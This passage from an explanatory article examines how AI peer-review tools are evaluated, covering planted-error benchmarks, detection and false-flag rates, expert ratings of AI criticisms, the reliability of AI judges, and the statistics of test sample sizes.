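High similarity between reviews of the same paper could be a good sign, since two reviewers who both notice that participants in the walking study chose their own groups should write similar things. Noticing the same flaw can't explain why reviews of different papers are so alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The gap in similarity was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR received, at 0.486 for fully AI-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest, some of which people had written with AI help. Scientists who compared reviews of papers from the Nature journals also found more overlap between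 AI reviewers than between human ones.

Automated reviewers from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers and had different designs. If that still holds, better models could make individual reviews more accurate while making a second AI opinion less useful.

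*Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article about AI in journal reviewing, warns that reviewers who privately rely on similar models will make correlated errors. An editor who doesn't know that three referees pasted a manuscript into the same chatbot may mistake their agreement for that of independent experts.

Using several tools together helps more with finding errors than with scoring, because only one of them has to catch an error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, and an editor who pools the reviews would have to sort through those from every system.

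## How is the error-catching rate measured?

Medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to test their referees long before anyone tested automated reviewers this way. The results of those tests are still the usual baseline for how well human referees catch errors.

In the experiment reported in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998), reviewers found an average of two out of eight weaknesses in an altered paper. The experiment mainly tested whether reviews improve when reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, or have to sign their reports. According to the BMJ, the medical journal about to publish the original paper, 420 people received the altered version, 221 replied, and nobody spotted more than five of the errors.

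A larger trial at the same journal gave similar figures. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers reported 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. Reviewers most often caught a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected the papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

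Training reviewers made little difference to how many errors they caught. In an earlier report on the trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues found that trained reviewers reported about three major errors and untrained reviewers about two, and that the benefit had disappeared six months later. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

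These counts include only what reviewers wrote down. One reviewer of a BMJ paper with eight planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that their review had listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one. A score of three out of eight may understate what that reviewer could detect, and one fatal flaw is enough for an editor to reject a paper.

AI reviewers now catch 70% or 80% of planted errors in some tests, but those figures aren't directly comparable to the 30% from the BMJ trials. The BMJ trials used flaws in the design of medical studies, while many of the errors in the AI tests are wrong numbers and formulas. A fair comparison would give people and AI reviewers the same altered papers and the same instructions.

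### Planting the errors and counting the catches

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues illustrates the procedure well because it includes steps that most earlier tests left out. The first step is to choose papers that the models can't have seen, since a model that had read an original during training might notice a changed number without checking anything. Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine learning preprints from 15 July 2026, both after the training data of every model ended. They also needed each paper's LaTeX source, the file from which it is typeset, so that the altered copies would look like the originals.

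They then planted errors of four types at three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. These are some of the changes they made.

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure quoted from another paper rises from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | A ratio in the abstract changes from 0.34 to 0.35 | 14 dwarf galaxies become 140 |
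| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A mass appears in a sum of pure numbers |
| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract contradicts the body about how fast computing costs grow |

Each paper has three altered copies, and each copy contains one error of each type. Across the three copies, every combination of type and severity occurs once. That would make 360 errors, but one paper had too few equations to alter, so the total is 357. A language model proposed each edit. A program accepted it only if the passage to be changed occurred exactly once in the paper, the edit left the citation labels alone and the file still compiled. A fourth copy of each paper was left unaltered to measure how often the reviewers object to things that are not wrong.

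Putting four errors in one copy might affect which ones reviewers catch, for instance if a blatant error draws attention away from a subtle one. The reviewers caught 47% of errors when the worst other error in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, so any such effect is probably small. No copy had only one error, so the benchmark can't show whether having several errors in a paper changes the catch rate.

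Someone then has to decide whether each report mentions each planted error. With twelve systems this took about 4,000 decisions, so Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took the majority verdict. The three agreed in 93.5% of cases. If the panel was split or unsure, one model rechecked the case with the full paper. One researcher also checked the decisions for a single paper and agreed with the panel on 96% of them. All five disagreements were errors that the panel counted as caught and the researcher did not, which suggests that the panel slightly overcounts catches. The detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

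The detection rate is then found by division, but 15 papers are a small sample, and another 15 would give a different figure. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. A program draws 15 papers at random from the original 15, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The program draws whole papers instead of single errors because all the errors in one paper may be unusually easy for a tool to catch, perhaps when its training covered the subject well.

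### What twelve systems caught

Six of the twelve systems were single language models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each counted as two systems, one given a one-sentence request for a referee report and the other given nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two more were versions of Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7 that could execute programs and fetch papers. The other four were Skepthical and three reviewers that were already available to the public. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that five systems caught with detailed instructions, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

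| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |

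A single overall rate hides most of the differences between types of error. GPT-5.5 and Claude Code have the same total in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 is better on general issues and Claude Code is better on numbers. An editor whose authors often misquote earlier work would learn little from the totals in the last column.

The public reviewers did worse. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 41% of the errors in astrophysics, though it reads only the first 15 pages. Two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the detector released with PaperAudit-Bench, caught less than 3% in either field. Their developers trained both on machine learning papers, so unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain the low rates.

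Severity mattered less than one might expect. These are the averages over all the systems except those two open models, again with astrophysics first.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9 / 22 | 13 / 31 | 24 / 52 |
| Numbers | 54 / 57 | 59 / 70 | 72 / 71 |
| Mathematics | 47 / 55 | 40 / 59 | 59 / 64 |
| General | 54 / 71 | 41 / 45 | 69 / 81 |

Only citations show a steep, steady rise in both fields. The last row dips because the subtle general errors include typing mistakes, which a model finds more easily than a "clear" error such as a reference to preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper. Severity labels are comparable only within one type of error, since a blatant citation error was harder to catch than a subtle error in a number.

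### How much depends on the instructions

With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%, a gap of 49 percentage points. In machine learning the gap was 53 points. Longer instructions narrowed the gap considerably, mostly by raising the weaker models' detection rates. The next table gives the detection rates in astrophysics for three sets of instructions. The figure in brackets is the percentage of the system's flags on unaltered papers that the checkers judged wrong.

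| System | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61 (9) | 69 (17) | 61 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 (1) | 53 (19) | 53 (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (7) | 21 (27) | 37 (6) |
| Claude Code | 29 (7) | 53 (17) | 61 (4) |

The 471-word version mainly names the four types of error and gives brief examples, and it helped Claude Opus 4.7 as much as the full instructions did. It also led to many more wrong flags, so a tester who looked only at detection rates would choose it for GPT-5.5 without noticing them.

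These results also weaken the case for Skepthical's more elaborate design. In astrophysics, Skepthical was nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 with the long instructions but less than two points ahead of GPT-5.5 with the short ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Anyone who reports that a new system beats a plain model should say how hard they tried to find good instructions for the plain model. Skepthical also costs about $2.41 and takes 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the long instructions averages $0.55 and two minutes. But Skepthical raised far fewer wrong flags than the model with the short instructions, and it did much better on citations.

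Having tools did not help unless the instructions led the model to use them. Given the one-sentence request, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any multi-line program, and it caught fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did without tools. Given the long instructions, it wrote 21 such programs, and its catch rate was higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7 under the same instructions, by 12 percentage points for errors in numbers and 16 for errors in mathematics. But it never fetched a cited paper in those runs, although it could have. This is probably why Skepthical, which has to fetch cited papers by design, did better on citations.

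### Wrong flags on unaltered papers

A tool could catch every planted error by objecting to every sentence, so a detection rate means little without a count of wrong objections. To count them, Zubeldia and colleagues had a model pick out the definite claims of error in each report on an unaltered paper, leaving out tentative remarks. Other models and programs then checked these claims.

Apart from the two small open models, every system in the main comparison had less than 9% of its flags judged wrong in astrophysics. In machine learning, the figure was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with long instructions. Skepthical had 2.8% of its flags judged wrong in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues call this share of wrong flags the false-positive rate. It differs from a false-alarm rate, which is the share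 of sound papers that are flagged.

Objections to mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, the checkers judged 30% of these objections wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Objections to mathematics made up half of the wrong objections in both fields.

Some of these figures may depend as much on how the objections were checked as on how well the reviewers performed. Mathematics flags were checked with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which could mark a correct objection as wrong if it misread an equation. It also seems less likely to reject Skepthical's objections than those of other reviewers. For general objections, the three judges' votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, far below the 0.90 or more they reached when matching reports to planted errors. No person checked either set of verdicts.

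The percentage of wrong flags can also rise when their number falls. On the machine learning papers, the long instructions cut GPT-5.5's wrong flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the share that were wrong rose from 9% to 13%. An author reading the report might still prefer the one produced with the long instructions.

### Other ways to plant errors

Zubeldia and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of error to plant. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) instead had a model list the main claims of each of 623 papers from ICML 2025 and then rewrite passages to undermine one claim at a time. Each error therefore fits its paper and affects a main claim. People checked 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid scientific errors. Most of the other eight only restated a limitation or assumption already in the paper.

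Xi and colleagues also wanted errors that were hard to find. After planting an error, they gave the altered paper to a fresh copy of the model that had written the error, told it that something was wrong, and discarded the error if the model found it. GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 of its own errors that reached this step. After a few more errors dropped out and the researchers randomly chose one per paper, 713 remained.

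Five models then had to return up to ten suspect passages from each paper. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its ten passages 39% of the time and among its top three 19% of the time. The other four scored between 20% and 35% with ten passages. These models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. They also don't show how many errors the models would catch in an ordinary paper, because Xi and colleagues had already removed the easy errors. A detection rate depends on how the testers chose the errors, so rates from different test sets are rarely comparable.

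To count a catch in *FLAWS*, a program compares the passage that the model returned with the altered passage, word by word:

similarity = 1 − (number of word edits needed to turn one into the other) / (number of words in the longer one)

If the altered text is "a walk raised marks by 8 points" and the model returns it without "points", one edit in seven words gives a similarity of about 0.86. Anything above 0.5 counts as a catch. The program also compares runs of sentences within longer passages, and a model judge can credit a catch that the program misses. This method is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a model gets full credit for quoting the right passage even if it misidentifies the error. A model can return at most ten short passages, so it can't score by quoting the whole paper.

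*Beyond Imitation* grades errors by how much damage they do. A model first maps the paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods. An error in a main claim has a distance of 0, an error in something directly linked to a main claim has a distance of 1, and so on. This produced 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers, and all the systems tested generally caught fewer as the distance grew. The approach followed a failed first attempt in which a model altered random sentences, sometimes changing a claim in the abstract and sometimes a trivial setting. Zubeldia and colleagues' severity levels instead mostly describe how obvious an error is. Writing 140 galaxies for 14 is an obvious error but easy to correct, while a small change to a formula may ruin a paper.

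Each system in *Beyond Imitation*'s main comparison could produce several reviews of a paper, usually four, and got credit if any of them mentioned the error. If a tool has a 30% chance of catching an error in one review, and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of four catches it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The reader of four reviews also has to sort through four sets of wrong objections. A detection rate should therefore always be reported with the number of reviews per paper.

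*Beyond Imitation* also measured the accuracy of its judge, OpenAI's o3 model, which makes a correction possible. On a sample, o3 recognised 86.8% of the genuine catches, and it credited a catch that could not have happened in only 0.1% of cases. If *s* is the first of these rates and *f* the second, then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 81%. The strict judge in *Beyond Imitation* probably makes tools look worse than they are, while Zubeldia and colleagues' panel seems to make them look slightly better.

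Dycke and Gurevych avoided the matching problem by comparing a tool's reviews of the original and altered papers. They used a text classifier to measure how much more the review of the altered paper dealt with soundness. The original paper acts as a control, so a tool gets no credit for complaints it would have made anyway. But Xi and colleagues point out that such a comparison doesn't show whether the tool located the error. PaperAudit-Bench, another test set from 2026, plants errors in machine learning papers and reports results by error type. According to Zubeldia and colleagues' comparison of test designs, it doesn't grade severity and only partly covers wrong flags.

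The error-catching rate also depends on how the task is worded. Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 13 papers with planted errors, in which models did poorly when asked to review a paper and better when asked to find errors in it. *FLAWS* uses the error-finding request, and Dycke and Gurevych use the review request. A conference that wants ordinary reviews should look at results from tests that used the review request.

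### Errors that researchers really made

Some testers use mistakes that got into papers by accident. SPOT, for example, contains 91 errors from 83 papers. According to Xi and colleagues, the errors came from notices that authors posted when withdrawing a paper from a preprint server and from discussions on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems with published work. People then confirmed and labelled each error.

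These errors occurred naturally, but a PubPeer comment may rest on a misunderstanding. Labelling is also slow, which keeps the sets small.

The answers may also be in a model's training data. SPOT and the test on withdrawn papers in *Beyond Imitation* both draw on a collection that ends in September 2024, so a current model may well have been trained on the withdrawal notices. *Beyond Imitation* ran this test without web search, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A tester could check for this by comparing errors that became public before the model's training data ended with errors that became public later. If the detection rate is much lower for the later errors, the model probably found some of the earlier ones because they were in its training data.

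Planted errors avoid most of this problem, but a tool with web access could find the original paper and compare the two versions. Using recent papers doesn't fully solve it either. Xi and colleagues note that the cutoff dates companies publish usually refer to the main phase of training, and that a model may have seen newer text in later phases.

### What can distort a rate

Planted errors can differ from real ones in how often each type occurs. Zubeldia and colleagues planted nearly equal numbers of each type, but real papers surely don't contain such an even mix. Nobody has measured the real mix, and which tool catches more errors depends on it. If half of all errors in astrophysics papers were numerical and the other three types shared the rest, Claude Code would catch 71% and GPT-5.5 would catch 68%, going by their rates for each type. If half were general issues, Claude Code would catch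 59% and GPT-5.5 65%.

Some planted errors are hardly errors. One of the subtle citation changes turned "the Schechter-like parametric model" into "the parametric model". The new sentence is vaguer but still true, and many good referees would let it pass. Thirty of the 357 errors are subtle general ones, such as misspellings and broken section references. A tool designed to ignore these, because its reports are for an editor and not a copy-editor, loses about eight percentage points from its error-catching rate. The BMJ trial avoided this by counting major and minor errors separately.

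Models write most of the inserted errors, so a test may over-represent mistakes that models easily think of. Edits that replace one statement with another often leave a contradiction in the paper, whereas many real faults are omissions, things the authors never did or never mentioned. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the only errors that every system missed were omissions.

Models from the same companies often plant the errors, review the papers and judge the results. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether judges favour reviews written by models from their own company. On average, a judge gave its own company's models error-catching scores 1.4 points lower than the other judges did in astrophysics and 0.2 points lower in machine learning, so the check found no sign of favouritism. It can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a certain style of review.

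Differences between test sets can also look like differences between fields. The machine learning papers were shorter than the astrophysics papers, with a median of 9 pages against 13, and had fewer than half as many equations. A different model also planted their errors. Most systems scored higher on the machine learning papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues give good evidence that familiarity with the literature explains part of the improvement in catching citation errors. For other types of error, some of the improvement may come from shorter papers or from errors that were easier to spot.

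### How many errors a test needs

Suppose one tool really catches 70% of errors and another 60%. A tester who gives each tool its own set of *n* errors will usually want a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting one this large. The standard formula for that is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen levels of risk. Here *n* is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 errors for each tool.

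If both tools read the same altered papers, part of the luck cancels, because a set with many easy errors raises both catch rates. The term in square brackets then shrinks by 2*r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)], where *r* is the correlation between the tools' catches.

| Correlation between the tools' catches | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 353 |
| 0.27 | 258 |
| 0.54 | 163 |

Zubeldia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions in astrophysics. The highest correlation between any two of the six reviewers or groups of reviewers they compared was 0.54. Sharing the errors therefore saves roughly a quarter to a half of the work, but nothing if the tools catch unrelated errors.

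The formula treats each error as an independent trial. That is reasonable for these papers, because a system that caught one error in a paper was not noticeably more likely to catch the others. If a tool tends to catch all the errors in a paper or none, a tester needs more papers, because adding errors to the existing ones won't help much.

Two reviewers tested on the same errors can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. In astrophysics, Skepthical's interval runs from about 64% to 77%, and that of GPT-5.5 with long instructions from 55% to 68%. The difference is still significant, because when the bootstrap recalculated both rates on the same redrawn papers, GPT-5.5 had the higher rate only about once in a thousand draws.

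Rates measured on smaller samples are much less certain. With only about 45 errors of each type in each field, GPT-5.5's lead over Skepthical on mathematical errors in machine learning, 91% to 78%, fell just short of statistical significance. Google's PAT found about 90% of 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. If that means 26 of 29, the 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 96%.

Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 65% one would take nearly 1,400 planted errors per tool if each tool is tested on a separate sample, or about 115 papers with twelve errors each. Zubeldia and colleagues spent $27 to $35 a paper on planting, reviewing and judging for all their systems together. At that rate, the test would cost at most about $4,000 in model fees. Having people check the verdicts would cost far more.

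## How many of the tool's objections are correct?

A tool can catch every error by objecting to everything, so testers also need to know its precision, the share of its objections that are correct. They can't measure this with planted errors, and no unaltered paper comes with a complete list of its errors. So, as Litvak notes, experts would have to check each issue a tool flags.

They would also have to decide which correct objections to count. Suppose a tool makes three objections to the walking study: the paper omits the number of pupils, it doesn't name the school, and the pupils chose their own groups. The first is false, because the number is in the paper. The second is reasonable but trivial, and the third is both correct and serious. The tool's precision is two in three if every correct objection counts, and one in three if only serious ones do.

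### Forty-five scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had experts judge individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The researchers chose papers whose original referee reports and pre-review manuscripts are public. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read those manuscripts. They could also open supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites, which the researchers blocked. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

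Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first judged whether a criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (pointing out a typo, for example) or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism *fully positive* if it is correct, rated significant (not just marginally so) and supported by enough evidence.

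The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, which serve as the human benchmarks below.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
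| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong or unclear more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human, and the other two did not differ significantly from that human on this combined measure.

The combined measure may favour short reviews. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and AI reviews contained 4.2. The human criticisms included small corrections, which can help an author but can't count as fully positive. A tool limited to five criticisms may also leave out its weakest ones, although Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for AI. In total, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms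 from the best human. The AI reviewers also had instructions to support every criticism with quotations, which probably raised their scores for evidence.

### How far the experts agreed

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 because they rated most of the criticisms correct. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and was 0.82.

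Both experts called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about 129. When at least one of them called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 22% of the time. In this mixed sample of human and AI reviews, the share of wrong criticisms is 4% if both experts must reject a criticism and 18% if one rejection is enough. Comparisons between reviewers are still informative because the same experts rated the reviewers being compared, but the 86.2% for GPT-5.2 is not an exact measure of how often its criticisms are correct.

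### What the AI reviewers got wrong

The scientists also commented on the reviews, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' faults into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not providing everything needed to reproduce its analysis. This was true, but the scientist explained that CERN keeps such material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Many of these AI criticisms were factually accurate, so testing only for correctness would miss the problem.

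In 37 comments, the scientists said that an AI reviewer had listed something as missing that was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction and gives the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the volume of material, because when the files are too long for the model to process at once, it summarises them and loses details. The scientists also often complained that the three AI reviewers repeated each other and that their reviews were vague or wordy.

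The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for checking statistics and reading the submitted code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had used the code to show that a paper described its central formula ambiguously. The scientist said they didn't regularly read code themselves because it takes so long.

### Criticisms that no human made

Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human referee had made. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The criticisms made only by AI reviewers were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the shared ones. The 26% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 16% to 35%, because a language model decided which criticisms matched and the researchers then corrected for its estimated error rates.

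One AI reviewer made about 27% of the points in a human review, compared with about 26% for a second human. All three AI reviewers together made 46% of the points, although they criticised the same part of the paper in 83% of cases.

The AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than the human reviewers did, which limits the benefit of using several. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviews. This sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference, because the human reviews were longer and longer reviews produce more pairs that can't match. At the average review lengths, each AI criticism would match about 0.9 criticisms in another AI review, and each human criticism would match about 0.3 in another human review, which is a threefold difference.

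### Automating the ratings

Repeating this study for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which uses an AI judge on 78 of the papers. The judge can open the paper's files and applies the same three steps. Precision is the share of a tool's criticisms that the judge rates fully positive. The benchmark also measures *coverage* (the researchers call it recall), which is the share of the fully positive human criticisms that the tool also makes. The F1 score combines the two:

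F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A tool needs both to score well. One with 90% precision and 10% coverage has an F1 of only 18%.

| Model | Fully positive, by experts | Precision, by AI judge | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
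| GPT-5.4 | not rated | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not rated | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not rated | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not rated | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

The newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models all have lower F1 scores than the older versions in the table. GPT-5.4 is more precise than GPT-5.2 but makes fewer of the points that experts valued.

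The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges on the 908 criticisms that two experts had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on correctness, agreeing with the main expert 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second expert did. They conclude that the AI judges agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other.

That result is weaker than it looks because the experts rated these criticisms correct 89% of the time, so a judge that called everything correct would agree with them 89% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement averaged about 87% across the two experts. A better test is whether a judge can recognise the wrong criticisms. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 that both experts had rejected. Ten of those 13 came from AI reviewers, and Kim and colleagues suspect that precise technical language made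 them look sound. GPT-5.4 also rejected 41 criticisms that both experts had accepted, often because the paper dealt with part of the concern.

Another reason for caution is that the AI judge's error varies between models. In the table, its figure for GPT-5.2 is 29 points higher than the experts', while its figure for Gemini 3.0 Pro is only three points higher. The slightly smaller set of papers can't explain a gap of 29 points. The judge's instructions may contribute, since they count any criticism that would genuinely improve the paper as significant, which is a low bar. The experts and the judge rank the three models in the same order, but an error that varies this much could easily reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

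Coverage depends partly on how many criticisms a tool may make. The papers have an average of ten fully positive human criticisms each, so a tool limited to five will usually miss some. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.4 to fifteen, its coverage rose from 27% to 42%. Its precision, as rated by the AI judge, also rose slightly, to 95.5%, so by that measure the lower limit had not been inflating it.

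More criticisms do not always help. OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made about 19 criticisms per paper with a precision of 58%, so roughly eight fell short. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, the same model made one or two that fell short, and its coverage was almost as high (39% against 41%).

### Criticisms that rest on a false premise

A criticism can sound reasonable and still depend on something untrue. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls a review point *misinformed* if it is a criticism with a false premise or a question that the paper already answers. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating 657 points from human reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. They judged 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions to be misinformed, so human reviewers often make these mistakes too.

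The false premise may be unstated. Suppose a referee says that the walkers may have been better at maths to begin with, so the authors should have compared the pupils' earlier marks. This assumes that the authors didn't. If the paper has a table of earlier marks, the criticism fails, even though the worry behind it is sensible.

To find such assumptions, *ReviewScore* uses a model to write out a criticism's stated and unstated premises, and a logic program to check that the conclusion follows from them. A judge then assesses each premise, and the criticism counts as misinformed if any premise is false. Judging the premises instead of the criticism as a whole raised GPT-5's F1 score for identifying misinformed arguments from 0.22 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Even so, the eight models tested agreed only moderately with the students (a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4 overall). Those models date from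 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Bare assertions were the hardest to judge, partly because some express value judgments that facts can't confirm.

A checker can also wrongly attribute the paper's own mistake to the reviewer. *HalluPeer* (2026), which presents a test set for detecting false statements in reviews, traces some false alarms to reviewers quoting exaggerated claims from the paper.

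*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) looks for mistaken criticisms in past peer-review disputes. When an author rejects a criticism, or two reviewers contradict each other, a language model uses the meta-review to judge who was right. Applied to 3,900 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, this method discarded about 6% of the distinct human comments as incorrect. When people checked a sample, its accuracy was 81% for disputes between reviewers but only 67% for disputes with authors. The latter figure was about 50% for rejected papers, because a negative meta-review often doesn't make clear who was right on a particular point.

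The benchmark then scores a tool's "correctness" from 1 to 5 by how well its comments match the remaining human ones. GPT-5.2 scored 3.91 and human reviewers 3.55. The benchmark skips topics that no human reviewer discussed, which avoids some unfair penalties, but it still measures agreement with a cleaned-up set of human reviews, so it doesn't directly estimate how many of a tool's objections are true. Every model also occasionally commented on a paper's figures although the researchers had given it only the text, a finding that doesn't depend on the human reviews.

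### Why estimates of precision differ so much

Published estimates of precision range from about a quarter to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things as correct. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a relatively easy standard. They built a checker on GPT-5 that looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and uses a second model to remove false alarms. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published machine learning papers, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%.

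The researchers checked their own tool, using 60 papers drawn from those in which it had already flagged a potentially serious mistake. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. People judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might affect a paper's results or seriously confuse a reader. If only those count, precision falls to 27%.

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts a criticism only if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for one, may not hold. On 100 ICLR submissions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, only 24% to 36% of the criticisms from each of five leading models met this standard. Claude Opus 5 found 74% of the known good criticisms, but only 29% of its own criticisms met the standard. With a Gemini model as the judge, a similar share of Claude Opus 5's criticisms met the standard (27%), but it found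 only 54% of the known good ones.

*PaperCritic* also describes a small model trained to meet this standard. Its precision was 47% on the ICLR papers and 76% on a slightly adapted version of PeerReview Bench. The same tool's precision can therefore vary widely between tests, though these two differed in their papers as well as their standards. A tool can also achieve high precision by making few objections. When the researchers trained a version without any reward for coverage, its precision rose to 65% but its coverage fell from 51% to 10%.

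### From criticisms to flagged papers

An editor may also use a tool to flag papers for closer scrutiny. The precision of those flags depends on how common serious flaws are, as well as on the tool.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 10% are seriously flawed. A tool catches 70% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 70 of the 100 flawed papers and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so 44% of its flags are right. If only 2% of the papers are flawed, it flags 14 of the 20 flawed papers and 98 of the 980 sound ones, and its precision falls to 12.5%. In general,

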